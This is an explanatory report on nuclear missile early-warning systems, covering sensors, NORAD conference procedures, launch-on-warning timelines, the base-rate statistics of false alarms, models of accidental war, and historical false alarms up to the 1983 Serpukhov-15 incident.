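# False alarms and forged orders in automated early-warning systems, and how they could lead to escalation

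## How does a missile warning become a decision to act?

An early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects a missile attack and reports it to a country's leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built theirs during the Cold War to support nuclear deterrence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) describes deterrence as preventing an attack by making its consequences unacceptable to the attacker. Deterrence works only if some forces can still strike back. Leaders who learn of an attack early enough can get bombers off the ground, or even fire missiles before the incoming warheads land.

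A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, so the early-warning system must determine within minutes whether an attack is under way. It has been wrong several times. A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening, whatever the cause. Such an alarm could lead to escalation, which is an increase in military readiness or force that makes war, or a wider war, more likely.

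The harm a false alarm can do depends largely on where it starts and how far it travels before somebody stops it. The most useful public account of this route is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two US senators who investigated a pair of false alarms in June 1980. It describes the sensors, the command posts and the calls between them.

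### What the satellites and radars detect

The first warning of a missile attack comes from infrared satellites, which detect the hot plume from a missile's motor as it burns during the first few minutes of flight. In 1980 the system compared each plume with infrared signatures recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. Because satellites detect the launch itself, they give the longest warning, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts at 25 to 30 minutes.

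Radar bounces radio waves off the missile itself, so it can track a missile after the motor has burned out, but only once the missile has climbed into the beam. The northern radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), gave about 15 minutes' warning of missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Submarines could fire from much closer. According to the National Security Archive, the system that watched for launches off the North American coast in the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning. By 1980, newer radars on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, called PAVE PAWS, did that job.

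In a real attack, the sensors should respond in a known order: satellites, PAVE PAWS if submarines have fired, BMEWS several minutes later, and finally PARCS, a radar that picks up long-range missiles near the end of their flight. The order in which they respond therefore helps show whether a warning is real. On 21 June 1978, a computer mistake in the PARCS system set off a seven-minute emergency call. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told his superior at the White House that an attack had looked very unlikely from the beginning, because PARCS was one of the last systems in the sequence.

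Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors using different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, must agree before anyone treats an attack as confirmed. Hart and Goldwater called it a fundamental feature of the design. However, the rule delays confirmation of a long-range missile until the missile comes within radar range.

### NORAD and the other command posts

Four command posts received the results. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America, worked from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992, had its post in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) was in the Pentagon, and its alternate was at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

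NORAD did most of the processing, on a set of computers known as 427M. One segment turned sensor data into displays and warnings, another tracked objects in orbit, and a communications segment formatted and routed messages. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, called the communications segment the most critical of the three because every message in or out passed through it. A fault there could alter a warning after NORAD's analysts had finished with it.

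The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent data directly to all four posts, so a duty officer at SAC had two versions of a submarine attack, one computed from the sensor data and one sent by NORAD. The direct feeds were meant to avoid the delay of a relay, because submarine missiles could destroy much of the warning network within minutes. Data from the remaining radars went only to NORAD, and the other posts saw only its analysis.

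The second version also worked as a check. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live displays as a mass attack. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on a memorandum in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers at SAC and the NMCC had noticed anomalies within sixty seconds, partly because they received data directly from the sensors.

### Three levels of conference call

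When a reading looked threatening, or merely ambiguous, the four posts began a formal telephone conference. In 1979-80 it had three levels.

The Missile Display Conference was a call in which the duty officers at the four posts compared their information until NORAD's commander judged whether a threat to North America existed. These calls were routine, but SAC could act before they ended. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to Carter that SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 kept them on the ground and relied on warning to launch them in time. The bomber force therefore had to raise its readiness on any missile warning, however unlikely. The SAC duty officer did this by sending crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and until June 1980 his instructions were to do so on any indication of attack.

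If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US officer. They had to judge the threat and direct the first steps to help forces survive it. During the November 1979 alarm, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, took off without the president. In June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. None of these aircraft was leaving to attack, but a foreign intelligence service watching them could not be sure of that.

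The last level, the Missile Attack Conference, added the president and all the other senior officials to consider retaliation. Hart and Goldwater wrote in October 1980 that nobody had ever convened one. The National Security Archive records that officials invited President Carter to a simulated Missile Attack Conference on 6 October 1977.

William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described the middle level from experience. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) recounts that at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the NMCC connected him to a call about a missile that a submarine had supposedly fired towards the Oregon coast. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and Brown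 but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. Odom added that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the president would have had only the same uncertain data.

### The arrangements today

The present US system keeps this layout with newer equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated January 2026), the Space Force has been deploying its current infrared satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, since 2011 and is working on their successors. PAVE PAWS and PARCS remain in service. An integrated warning and assessment system combines the data and still relies on dual phenomenology.

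*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored instruction from September 2011, which the military may since have replaced. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), SAC's successor in charge of nuclear forces, issued the instruction. It divides warning into detection (picking out a launch from the background), discrimination (deciding whether the launch is threatening) and notification (sending the result to command centers). NORAD's commander still validates and assesses an attack on North America, and the conference calls are now named the National Event Conference and the National Threat Conference. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president joins an emergency conference if the systems identify "an attack or an anomalous event".

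The same 2011 instruction sets a different standard for warning of shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad. Warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous, but shorter-range missiles arrive so soon that commanders prefer a fast report to an unambiguous one and accept more false reports. The same infrared satellites are used for both kinds of warning.

Much less is public about Russia. In 2012 the National Security Archive described a Soviet system from the 1980s called Perimeter. Soviet planners wanted it in case an American strike killed the country's leaders before they could give orders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with the leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos. The system may have been operational into the early 1990s. The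 Archive wrote that only Russian declassification could show what became of it.

### Launch on warning and the president's minutes

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. The National Security Archive (2019) traces its place in US strategy to the late 1970s. The argument for it is that a first strike might destroy the command system as well as missiles in known silos, so a country that waits may lose the means to retaliate.

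No official schedule for such a launch is public. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, estimated one for the case of a Russian attack.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials alert the president and connect advisers |
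| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives a decision and proves their identity |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
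| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

That leaves about seven minutes for the decision, which fits the estimate of less than ten in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The order of events matters as much as the total time, because in Blair's sequence the president hears about the attack, and may already have heard a recommendation, before any radar has confirmed the satellite reports. The radar confirmation needed for dual phenomenology comes partway through the deliberation.

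Submarine-launched missiles might arrive in half the time, or around 15 minutes, according to the same 2021 primer. In Blair's schedule, the steps other than deliberation take about 15 minutes in total, so the president would have no time to think unless people skipped or shortened some of those steps.

Other estimates allow more time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that launching land-based missiles takes two minutes and launching submarine-based ones takes twelve, which leaves at most 28 and 18 minutes, respectively, for all earlier steps, including the warning crews' work.

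The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no rule requires a president to launch on warning, that US forces can withstand an initial attack, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Submarines at sea could still retaliate after the warheads had landed, which is a strong reason to wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that some outside analysts would give up the option of prompt launch because the time pressure could lead to an accidental one. Odom, the man on the four o'clock call, also wrote a critique of the option while he was at the White House.

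Authentication proves, usually with secret codes, that a message comes from someone entitled to send it. Blair's schedule includes it twice. The president reads codes from a card, which Brookings (2020) calls the "biscuit", and the launch crews then compare codes in the order with codes they hold. Neither check tests whether the attack is real, so a president who believed a false alarm would pass both.

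### Four kinds of error

False alarms and false orders enter this chain at different points, and a safeguard at one point may do nothing at another.

A warning system can mistake a real object for a missile. In October 1979, radar correctly tracked a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, but the system misidentified it as a missile off Oregon. A second sensor of a different type is a good defense against this kind of error, because it will seldom misidentify the same object in the same way.

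A computer or communication line can also produce a false report when no sensor has detected anything. This happened in November 1979 because of the test scenario, and in June 1980 because of a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. Officers can catch such an error by checking the sensor feeds directly, if they have access to them.

An adversary can use spoofing, which means sending false data or a false message to trick the recipient into believing it is genuine. Unlike errors from a broken chip, spoofed data may be designed to pass the cross-checks if the adversary knows about them.

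The remaining error is in the launch order itself, which someone might forge or an authorized sender might transmit by mistake. Blair wrote that he personally knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Codes protect against an impostor, but much less against a headquarters that has the right codes and makes a mistake.

### Which steps the machine performs

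The warning chain has been partly automated for decades, meaning that machines carry out some steps without waiting for a person. Computers matched plumes to stored signatures, and Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system was designed to send warnings to the other command centers automatically. In 1980 Brown called the system "semi-automated" and said that short missile flight times made this necessary.

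Decision support is software that interprets data or recommends an action while a person decides. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* distinguishes early warning, in which sensors detect a launch, from decision support, which gives commanders a wider, real-time view of the situation. The line between them is blurry in practice, because a display that predicts where missiles will land is already interpreting the data for the officer.

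"Human in the loop" means that a step cannot take effect until a person acts. The phrase is close to meaningless unless the step is named. For instance, a person may have to approve the launch, while software alone decides which sensor readings that person sees. As the Archive described it, Perimeter had humans in the loop because it kept a few officers in the bunker, but it was designed to work without the political leadership.

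US policy requires human involvement in more than the launch. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, commits to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, according to the Congressional Research Service. "Informing" seems to include the warning chain. The quoted policy doesn't specify how much of that chain a person must check by hand and how much they may accept from a screen.

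## Why are most alarms false even when the sensors are accurate?

Officers who receive a missile warning can mistakenly dismiss a real attack or believe in one that isn't happening. Signal detection theory, the study of decisions that involve picking out a faint signal from background noise, explains why a system built never to miss an attack will produce false alarms. A related piece of probability theory explains why nearly all of its alarms can be false even if its sensors rarely make mistakes.

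### Hits, misses and the threshold

Besides false alarms, a detector can produce hits (alarms during a real attack), misses (no alarm during a real attack) and correct rejections (no alarm when there is no attack).

Infrared satellites detect many harmless heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground. Designers therefore have to set a threshold for how closely a reading must resemble a missile's plume before the system reports it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system more likely to miss faint or unusual launches. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem".

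Moving the alarm threshold on a given sensor makes false alarms less likely only by making missed attacks more likely, and vice versa. A better sensor, or a second one, can reduce both errors, although *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, argued that nobody can make one less likely without making the other more likely.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way. Acting on an alarm does harm if the alarm is false, so the expected harm is (1 − p) times the cost of acting wrongly. Waiting does harm if the alarm is real, so the expected harm is p times the cost of failing to act. Acting is therefore the better choice only if:

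p / (1 − p) > cost of acting wrongly / cost of failing to act

The left-hand side is the odds that the attack is real. Starting bomber engines by mistake does little harm compared with losing the bombers on the ground. If the loss would be 10,000 times as bad, odds of 1 to 10,000 are enough to justify starting the engines. A president who thought that starting a nuclear war by mistake was ten times as bad as failing to launch before impact would need odds above 10 to 1, or a probability above about 91%, before launching missiles. Submarines that can retaliate later make waiting less harmful, so they raise the required odds further.

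There are no agreed figures for these harms. Even so, the rule shows that a decision-maker needs to know the probability that this particular alarm is real, and the sensors' accuracy alone isn't enough to work that out.

### The base rate

The probability that an alarm is real depends on the base rate, or how often real attacks occur, as well as on the sensors' error rates. Bayes's theorem combines the two to calculate this probability. The numbers below are only illustrative.

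Most alarms are false, even when the sensors are accurate, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system produces 100 serious false alarms a year, a real attack comes once a century, and the system always detects it. Over a century there will be 10,000 false alarms and one real alarm, so only about 1 alarm in 10,000 is real. This is true even if the system has also correctly rejected millions of harmless readings, as it may well have.

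If a second, independent sensor always confirms a real attack but wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000, then over the century it confirms ten false alarms and the one real attack. A confirmed alarm is therefore real 1 time in 11, or about 9% of the time. That is much better than with one sensor, but a confirmed alarm is still probably false, and 9% is far below the 91% that the president in the earlier example would need.

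The improvement also depends on the two sensors being independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables or causes errors in several checks thought to be independent. In 1961, for example, a single fault cut communication lines that SAC had believed were separate. Suppose 1% of the false alarms have a cause that triggers both sensors. That adds 100 confirmed false alarms over the century to the ten or so that occur by chance, and the probability that a confirmed alarm is real falls to about 0.9%. Making the second sensor more accurate would then barely help, because most of the remaining errors come from the shared cause.

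Finally, suppose that leaders expect an attack within the year. They would then expect one real attack and, with two independent sensors, an average of 0.1 confirmed false alarms that year. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises from 9% to about 91%, although the sensors haven't changed.

| Evidence for the attack | Chance it is real, if attacks come once a century | Chance it is real, if leaders rightly expect one this year |
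|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01% | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 9% | 91% |
| Two sensors, with 1% of false alarms fooling both | 0.9% | 48% |

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can measure the base rate. Leaders have to estimate it from intelligence and the state of relations with the other side. They can reasonably take an alarm more seriously when they have good evidence that an attack is coming. But if they expect an attack that isn't coming, a false alarm they would have dismissed in a quiet month looks convincing.

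NORAD's procedures took such expectations into account. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two of them justified high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence pointing to an attack could therefore stand in for the second sensor. In the illustrative example, this would be a poor substitute, because an alarm from one sensor is real only 1% of the time even if leaders are right to expect an attack that year. Blair also reported that NORAD worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack, so an ordinary breakdown could count as evidence of one.

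### How many alarms there were

The example's 100 alarms a year is close to the real American numbers for the late 1970s. Marsh published counts for 1977 to 1983 from a February 1984 letter by the Air Force's Space Command.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
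| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The first two columns of counts are both for Missile Display Conferences, the lowest of the three levels of emergency call. Officers held the routine ones when an event was neither threatening nor ambiguous, or when a change to a sensor might produce odd readings. They held the others when sensors detected something that might have threatened North America. Six of the nearly 19,000 conferences in seven years led to a Threat Assessment Conference, or about 1 in 3,100.

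Some of these alarms followed real missile launches, so they were not false in the ordinary sense. For example, Hart and Goldwater list a Threat Assessment Conference in March 1980 that followed the launch of four Soviet submarine missiles in a training exercise. The table probably leaves out most errors that began in a computer or a communication line. NORAD staff told the senators that these errors happened perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

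The number of possible-threat conferences rose sixfold over the period. Marsh explained that NORAD had brought in more sensitive sensors that needed testing, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The absence of Threat Assessment Conferences after 1980 isn't clear evidence of improvement, because by then, according to Marsh, NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site didn't confirm a report. In earlier years, the same report had led to a higher-level call. The counts therefore reflect changes in procedure as well as how often the sensors were wrong.

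Later writing often quotes a total of 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms, but the possible-threat conferences in Marsh's table, which covers 1977 to 1983, add up to 999. A further 153 conferences in 1984 would exactly explain the difference, but that is a guess from the arithmetic, so 999 is the safer figure.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. They give no reason, and they warn that the lack of newer data doesn't mean the alarms have stopped.

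The Soviet side never had a comparable public count. Pavel Podvig (2025), who studies Russian nuclear forces, describes the record of Soviet incidents as fragmentary, with almost no documents and most information coming from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

### How often two false alarms overlap

Dual phenomenology protects against a false alarm from one type of sensor. It can still fail if satellites and radars happen to produce false alarms at the same time, and it's possible to estimate how often this should happen.

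Suppose the satellites produce λ1 false alarms a year, each lasting a time τ1, and the radars produce λ2 a year, each lasting τ2. Take one satellite alarm. A radar alarm will overlap with it if the radar alarm starts no more than τ2 before the satellite alarm does, so that it is still going, or no more than τ1 after. The window for an overlap is therefore τ1 + τ2 long, and on average λ2 × (τ1 + τ2) radar alarms will start within it. Multiplying by the number of satellite alarms gives:

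overlaps per year ≈ λ1 × λ2 × (τ1 + τ2)

The approximation works as long as the alarms are short and fairly rare. With 100 of each a year, all lasting six minutes, the window is 12 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so there would be 100 × 100 × 12 / 525,600 = 0.23 overlaps a year, or one about every 4.4 years. Because the formula multiplies the two rates, cutting both to a tenth would make overlaps a hundred times rarer.

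Marsh did a similar calculation and got a much more reassuring result. She compared two versions of launch on warning, one in which the president acts on a single type of sensor and one in which both types must agree. She assumed one serious false alarm a year, based on the Threat Assessment Conferences. For a president willing to act on one type of sensor, she estimated that the shortest expected time to an accidental war was about one year.

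If both sensors had to agree, two false alarms would have to overlap for long enough to carry out a launch order, which Marsh assumed takes three minutes. A land-based missile has a flight time of about 30 minutes, so the second alarm must start within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the probability of this is 27 / 525,600, or about 0.00005, and the expected wait is about 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the second alarm must start within nine minutes, and the expected wait is 58,400 years.

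The gap between 4.4 years and 19,467 years comes from the choice of which alarms to count. The shorter figure is based on roughly the number of conferences on possible threats, and the longer one, Marsh's, on only the few that went to the next level. Her approach has some merit, since officers resolve most alarms quickly and an overlap alone wouldn't convince anyone. The two sensors would also have to agree roughly on where the missiles came from and where they were going. She thought even 19,467 years was too short, because her calculation includes cases in which both false alarms come from the same type of sensor.

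However, both calculations assume that the alarms are independent, and this is where I think the comforting answer breaks down.

A harmless rocket has a hot plume and reflects radar, so infrared and radar sensors can both detect it correctly and still raise a false alarm. Marsh acknowledged that sabotage would shorten the wait for two false alarms to coincide, and an adversary who could trigger one might well time a second to match it.

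### Models of accidental war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war from the number of false alarms. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to study a crisis in which a country was prepared to launch on warning. They concluded that there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

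In this kind of model, officers have a limited time after every alarm to find out whether it is false before leaders must either launch or risk losing their missiles. If the time needed to resolve an alarm is exponentially distributed with a mean of y minutes, and leaders have w minutes, the probability that the alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y).

Barrett and colleagues later used the same approach, and their inputs give very different results for land-based and submarine missiles. Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. For a US president willing to act on one type of sensor, their most likely value for w is about 20 minutes if the missiles seem to come from land and 3.25 minutes if they seem to come from submarines. With these values, the formula gives a 0.3% chance that an alarm about land-based missiles outlasts the decision time, and a 40% chance for submarine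 missiles.

At the 1980 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 12 possible-threat alarms. The chance that at least one lasted longer than the time available for a decision would be about 4% if they all indicated land-based missiles and over 99% if they all indicated submarine-launched missiles. Different assumptions about the type of missile could therefore produce an estimate of 50% or almost any other figure.

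Barrett and colleagues point out that the 50% estimate by Wallace and colleagues is the chance of an unresolved alarm if a crisis occurs, and doesn't account for how likely a crisis is. It is also not the chance of war, because a leader facing such an alarm could decide to wait. Marsh had already criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey on similar grounds, because it counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and made retaliation automatic once time ran out.

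Barrett and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a disaster down into the events that must happen together to cause it. In their main pathway, a false alarm reaches a Threat Assessment Conference, officials promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and a leader orders a launch. During a crisis, an unresolved lower-level alarm can also start the sequence. They included nuclear terrorism that looked like a missile attack, but it added little to the total risk.

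Nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs, so each input had a range, and the model ran 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The estimate of how often crises happen came from Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has also worked on nuclear risk.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Possible-threat alarms a year | 43 to 255 | NORAD counts, 1977–83 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences a year | 0 or 2 | NORAD counts, 1977–83 |
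| Chance of a US-Russian crisis each year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Hellman's reading of about 50 years of history |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 |
| Chance that a leader launches after a false alarm reaches the top level, in calm times | One-third on average | One case, in 1995, with no launch |
| The same chance during a crisis | One-half on average | No cases |

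Barrett and colleagues estimated that the average probability of an inadvertent nuclear war is 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. Over 50 years, the low end of this range would mean about a 1% chance of war and the high end about a 97% chance. When they assumed that leaders never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1% a year and the median to 0.3%, with an interval from 0.001% to 5%.

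The last two inputs in the table are the weakest, because there is only one relevant case in calm times and none in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated on the single case, in which a leader didn't launch. This standard statistical method gives an average of one-third because there is so little evidence, not because anyone has reason to think leaders would launch a third of the time. The method also means that if false alarms had been rarer, the model would give a higher chance of officials promoting one, because there would be fewer past cases in which they had declined to. Reducing the number of alarms therefore lowers the estimated risk by less than one would expect.

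The estimate may be too high, for example because crises may have become rarer since the Cold War, but it may also be too low because the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to any single figure. One such trend is that the risk depends heavily on the time available to respond. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed that the other was doing so, the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

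The lack of a nuclear war so far doesn't narrow the range of plausible annual probabilities by much. Barrett and colleagues calculated that the 37 years without an inadvertent war from 1975 to 2012 rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 8%.

*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2018) uses Bayes's theorem to look back over 66 years and puts the expected probability of nuclear war in that time at more than 50%, or a little over 1% a year if spread evenly. This includes crises and conventional wars that turn nuclear as well as accidents and misperceptions, so it doesn't isolate the risk from false alarms. Hellman's rough estimate for all causes is also about 1% a year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that breaking a catastrophe down into sequences of events can help reveal dangers people would otherwise overlook, but accepts that methods from nuclear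 power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to deterrence.

These estimates are all near 1%, but their agreement is only limited evidence that they are accurate. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis probability from Hellman, so those two results are not independent. The Barrett estimate also covers only inadvertent war, while the other two cover every route to nuclear war.

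## When have sensors taken harmless objects for missiles?

In the best-known false alarms that began with a sensor, the sensor was working and had picked up something real, such as a radar echo from the moon or sunlight on clouds. A computer or radar crew then mistook it for missiles.

A warning system's classifier sorts each sensor reading into a category, such as "missile", "satellite" or "background", using rules that its designers wrote in advance.

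### Thule, October 1960

In October 1960, a new BMEWS radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive writes that people quickly realized the report was false, but its summary omits who decided this and how long it took.

A familiar weakness of pulsed radar is probably at least part of what went wrong at Thule. A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. An echo from a missile 4,000 km away comes back in about 0.03 seconds. The moon is about 384,000 km away, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar may have sent many more pulses. If the computer matches the late echo to one of the recent pulses, it will calculate that the object is only a few thousand kilometers away.

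The radar's designers could have looked up the moon's position in an almanac, but they apparently hadn't considered that the radar was powerful enough to detect an echo from it.

### Mount Hebo, October 1979

The four o'clock call that Odom answered on 3 October 1979 began with an Air Force radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, one of three warning radars on the West Coast. The radar was an old model, nicknamed the "Fuzzy-7", which the Air Force planned to replace with PAVE PAWS. It indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast.

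Odom wrote that the NMCC duty officer should technically have started a "NUCFLASH" conference, a more urgent call that would have included General David Jones, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, along with Brzezinski and Brown. With no second radar confirming the track and only minutes left, the officer chose to do less than the procedure required.

The other radars' failure to detect anything was strong evidence against a missile if they covered the same stretch of sea, but hardly evidence at all if they didn't. Odom's memo doesn't specify whether they did.

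The usual explanation for the alarm is that sensors detected the spent rocket body already mentioned as it fell out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* likewise describes an incoming space object. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, told Brzezinski that the cause was still unknown. Investigators had found no sign of a malfunction. A Soviet space object falling out of orbit could have produced the track, but further investigation had made this look less probable, and the software should have been able to tell such an object from a submarine missile. Odom thought investigators might remain "indefinitely uncertain". They may have learned more later, but the rocket body is better treated as a likely cause than as an established one.

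If it was a space object, a brief radar track could explain the confusion. A radar measures an object's position several times over a short part of its path. The computer then extends the path forwards to estimate where the object will land, and backwards to estimate where it came from. A satellite in a stable orbit is easy to rule out because its path never meets the ground. But an object falling out of orbit will come down, as a warhead does. If the radar has tracked it only briefly, small measurement errors can make its path seem to begin at the surface of the sea.

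A few weeks earlier, PARCS had also reported a track with "high confidence". Odom noted that the radar had tracked the object accurately, but the system had misidentified it. The Pentagon's operations staff later reported that it was a decaying space object.

### The Kurile Islands, March 1980

On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the objects really were Soviet missiles. The mistake was about where they might be going.

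Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that the system had detected launches from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, which was not unusual. One missile worried the duty officers because its "fan", the area in which it could still land given the measurements so far, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A fan is wide at first because a small error in the speed or direction measured early in the flight becomes a large error in the predicted landing point. It narrows as the sensors collect more data.

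SAC changed the readiness of its forces at 21:30. At 21:32, NORAD and the NMCC started a Threat Assessment Conference, and the president's airborne command post began to taxi. Odom was on the line within a minute. The officers ended the conference after five minutes because they had determined that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. SAC had acted about seven minutes before anybody could rule out an attack.

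Odom mentioned two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater later counted four launches in the same exercise. Odom thought the officers might have been able to avoid the conference, but he considered it prudent based on what he had heard on the line. I think that is fair, since officers can't tell a test from an attack using only an early fan that includes North America. They needed more tracking, which took only a few minutes in this case.

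### Serpukhov-15: how sunlight could look like five missiles

The first Soviet warning satellites, part of a system called Oko ("eye"), watched the Earth's edge, while American satellites looked down on its whole surface. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the Soviet design was meant to reduce the chance that natural phenomena would resemble missiles. Podvig writes that Oko's sensors could detect a burning motor against the background of space, but not against the Earth's surface.

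The satellites followed elongated orbits and took turns watching the American missile fields from high above the northern hemisphere. From there, the United States appeared as a thin line near the Earth's edge, and the satellites viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle. This angle also helped because sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds had to pass through a long stretch of air, which absorbed much of the infrared before it reached the satellite.

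On 26 September 1983, this design seems to have failed because of an unusual alignment of the satellite, the sun and clouds. The best public explanation is a reconstruction by outside analysts in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). They worked out the positions of the satellite and the sun, but they describe the part about the clouds as a guess.

Shortly after midnight Moscow time, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was close to the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up. From there, the sun was directly behind the main US missile field, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

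Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one place. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors and sent much more light directly to the sensors. This effect, called specular reflection, also causes the glare of a low sun on a lake. Very high clouds also had much less air above them to absorb the infrared. The designers had chosen the grazing view to remove reflected sunlight, but under these conditions it would have greatly increased the amount reaching the sensors.

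The sensors detected a bright infrared signal from the direction of a missile field, and the software classified it as the plume of a rising missile. The signal was sunlight reflected by clouds. As different clouds began to reflect the light, the number of reported launches rose from one to five.

Some other evidence supports this explanation. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) says that a high-level Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. The following year, the Soviet Union appears to have begun using a satellite that viewed the same fields from a very different angle. Both suggest that sunlight was the problem, but neither confirms that clouds over Montana reflected it like mirrors.

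Oko began limited operations in 1978, but the military formally accepted it for service only in December 1982, so this was its first autumn in full service. The alignment would not have caused an alarm without high clouds in the right places, and a test program could easily have missed that combination.

### Why Petrov reported a false alarm

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control center south of Moscow. His job was to assess any satellite warning and pass his assessment to the command post of the early-warning army, which ran the satellites and radars. The computer first reported one launch. A few minutes later it reported several more, which changed the message to a "missile attack" warning.

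Petrov later told *The Washington Post* that he and his crew spent the first 15 seconds in shock. According to a note printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), he judged the report false less than five minutes after the alert began. By then, his crew had checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

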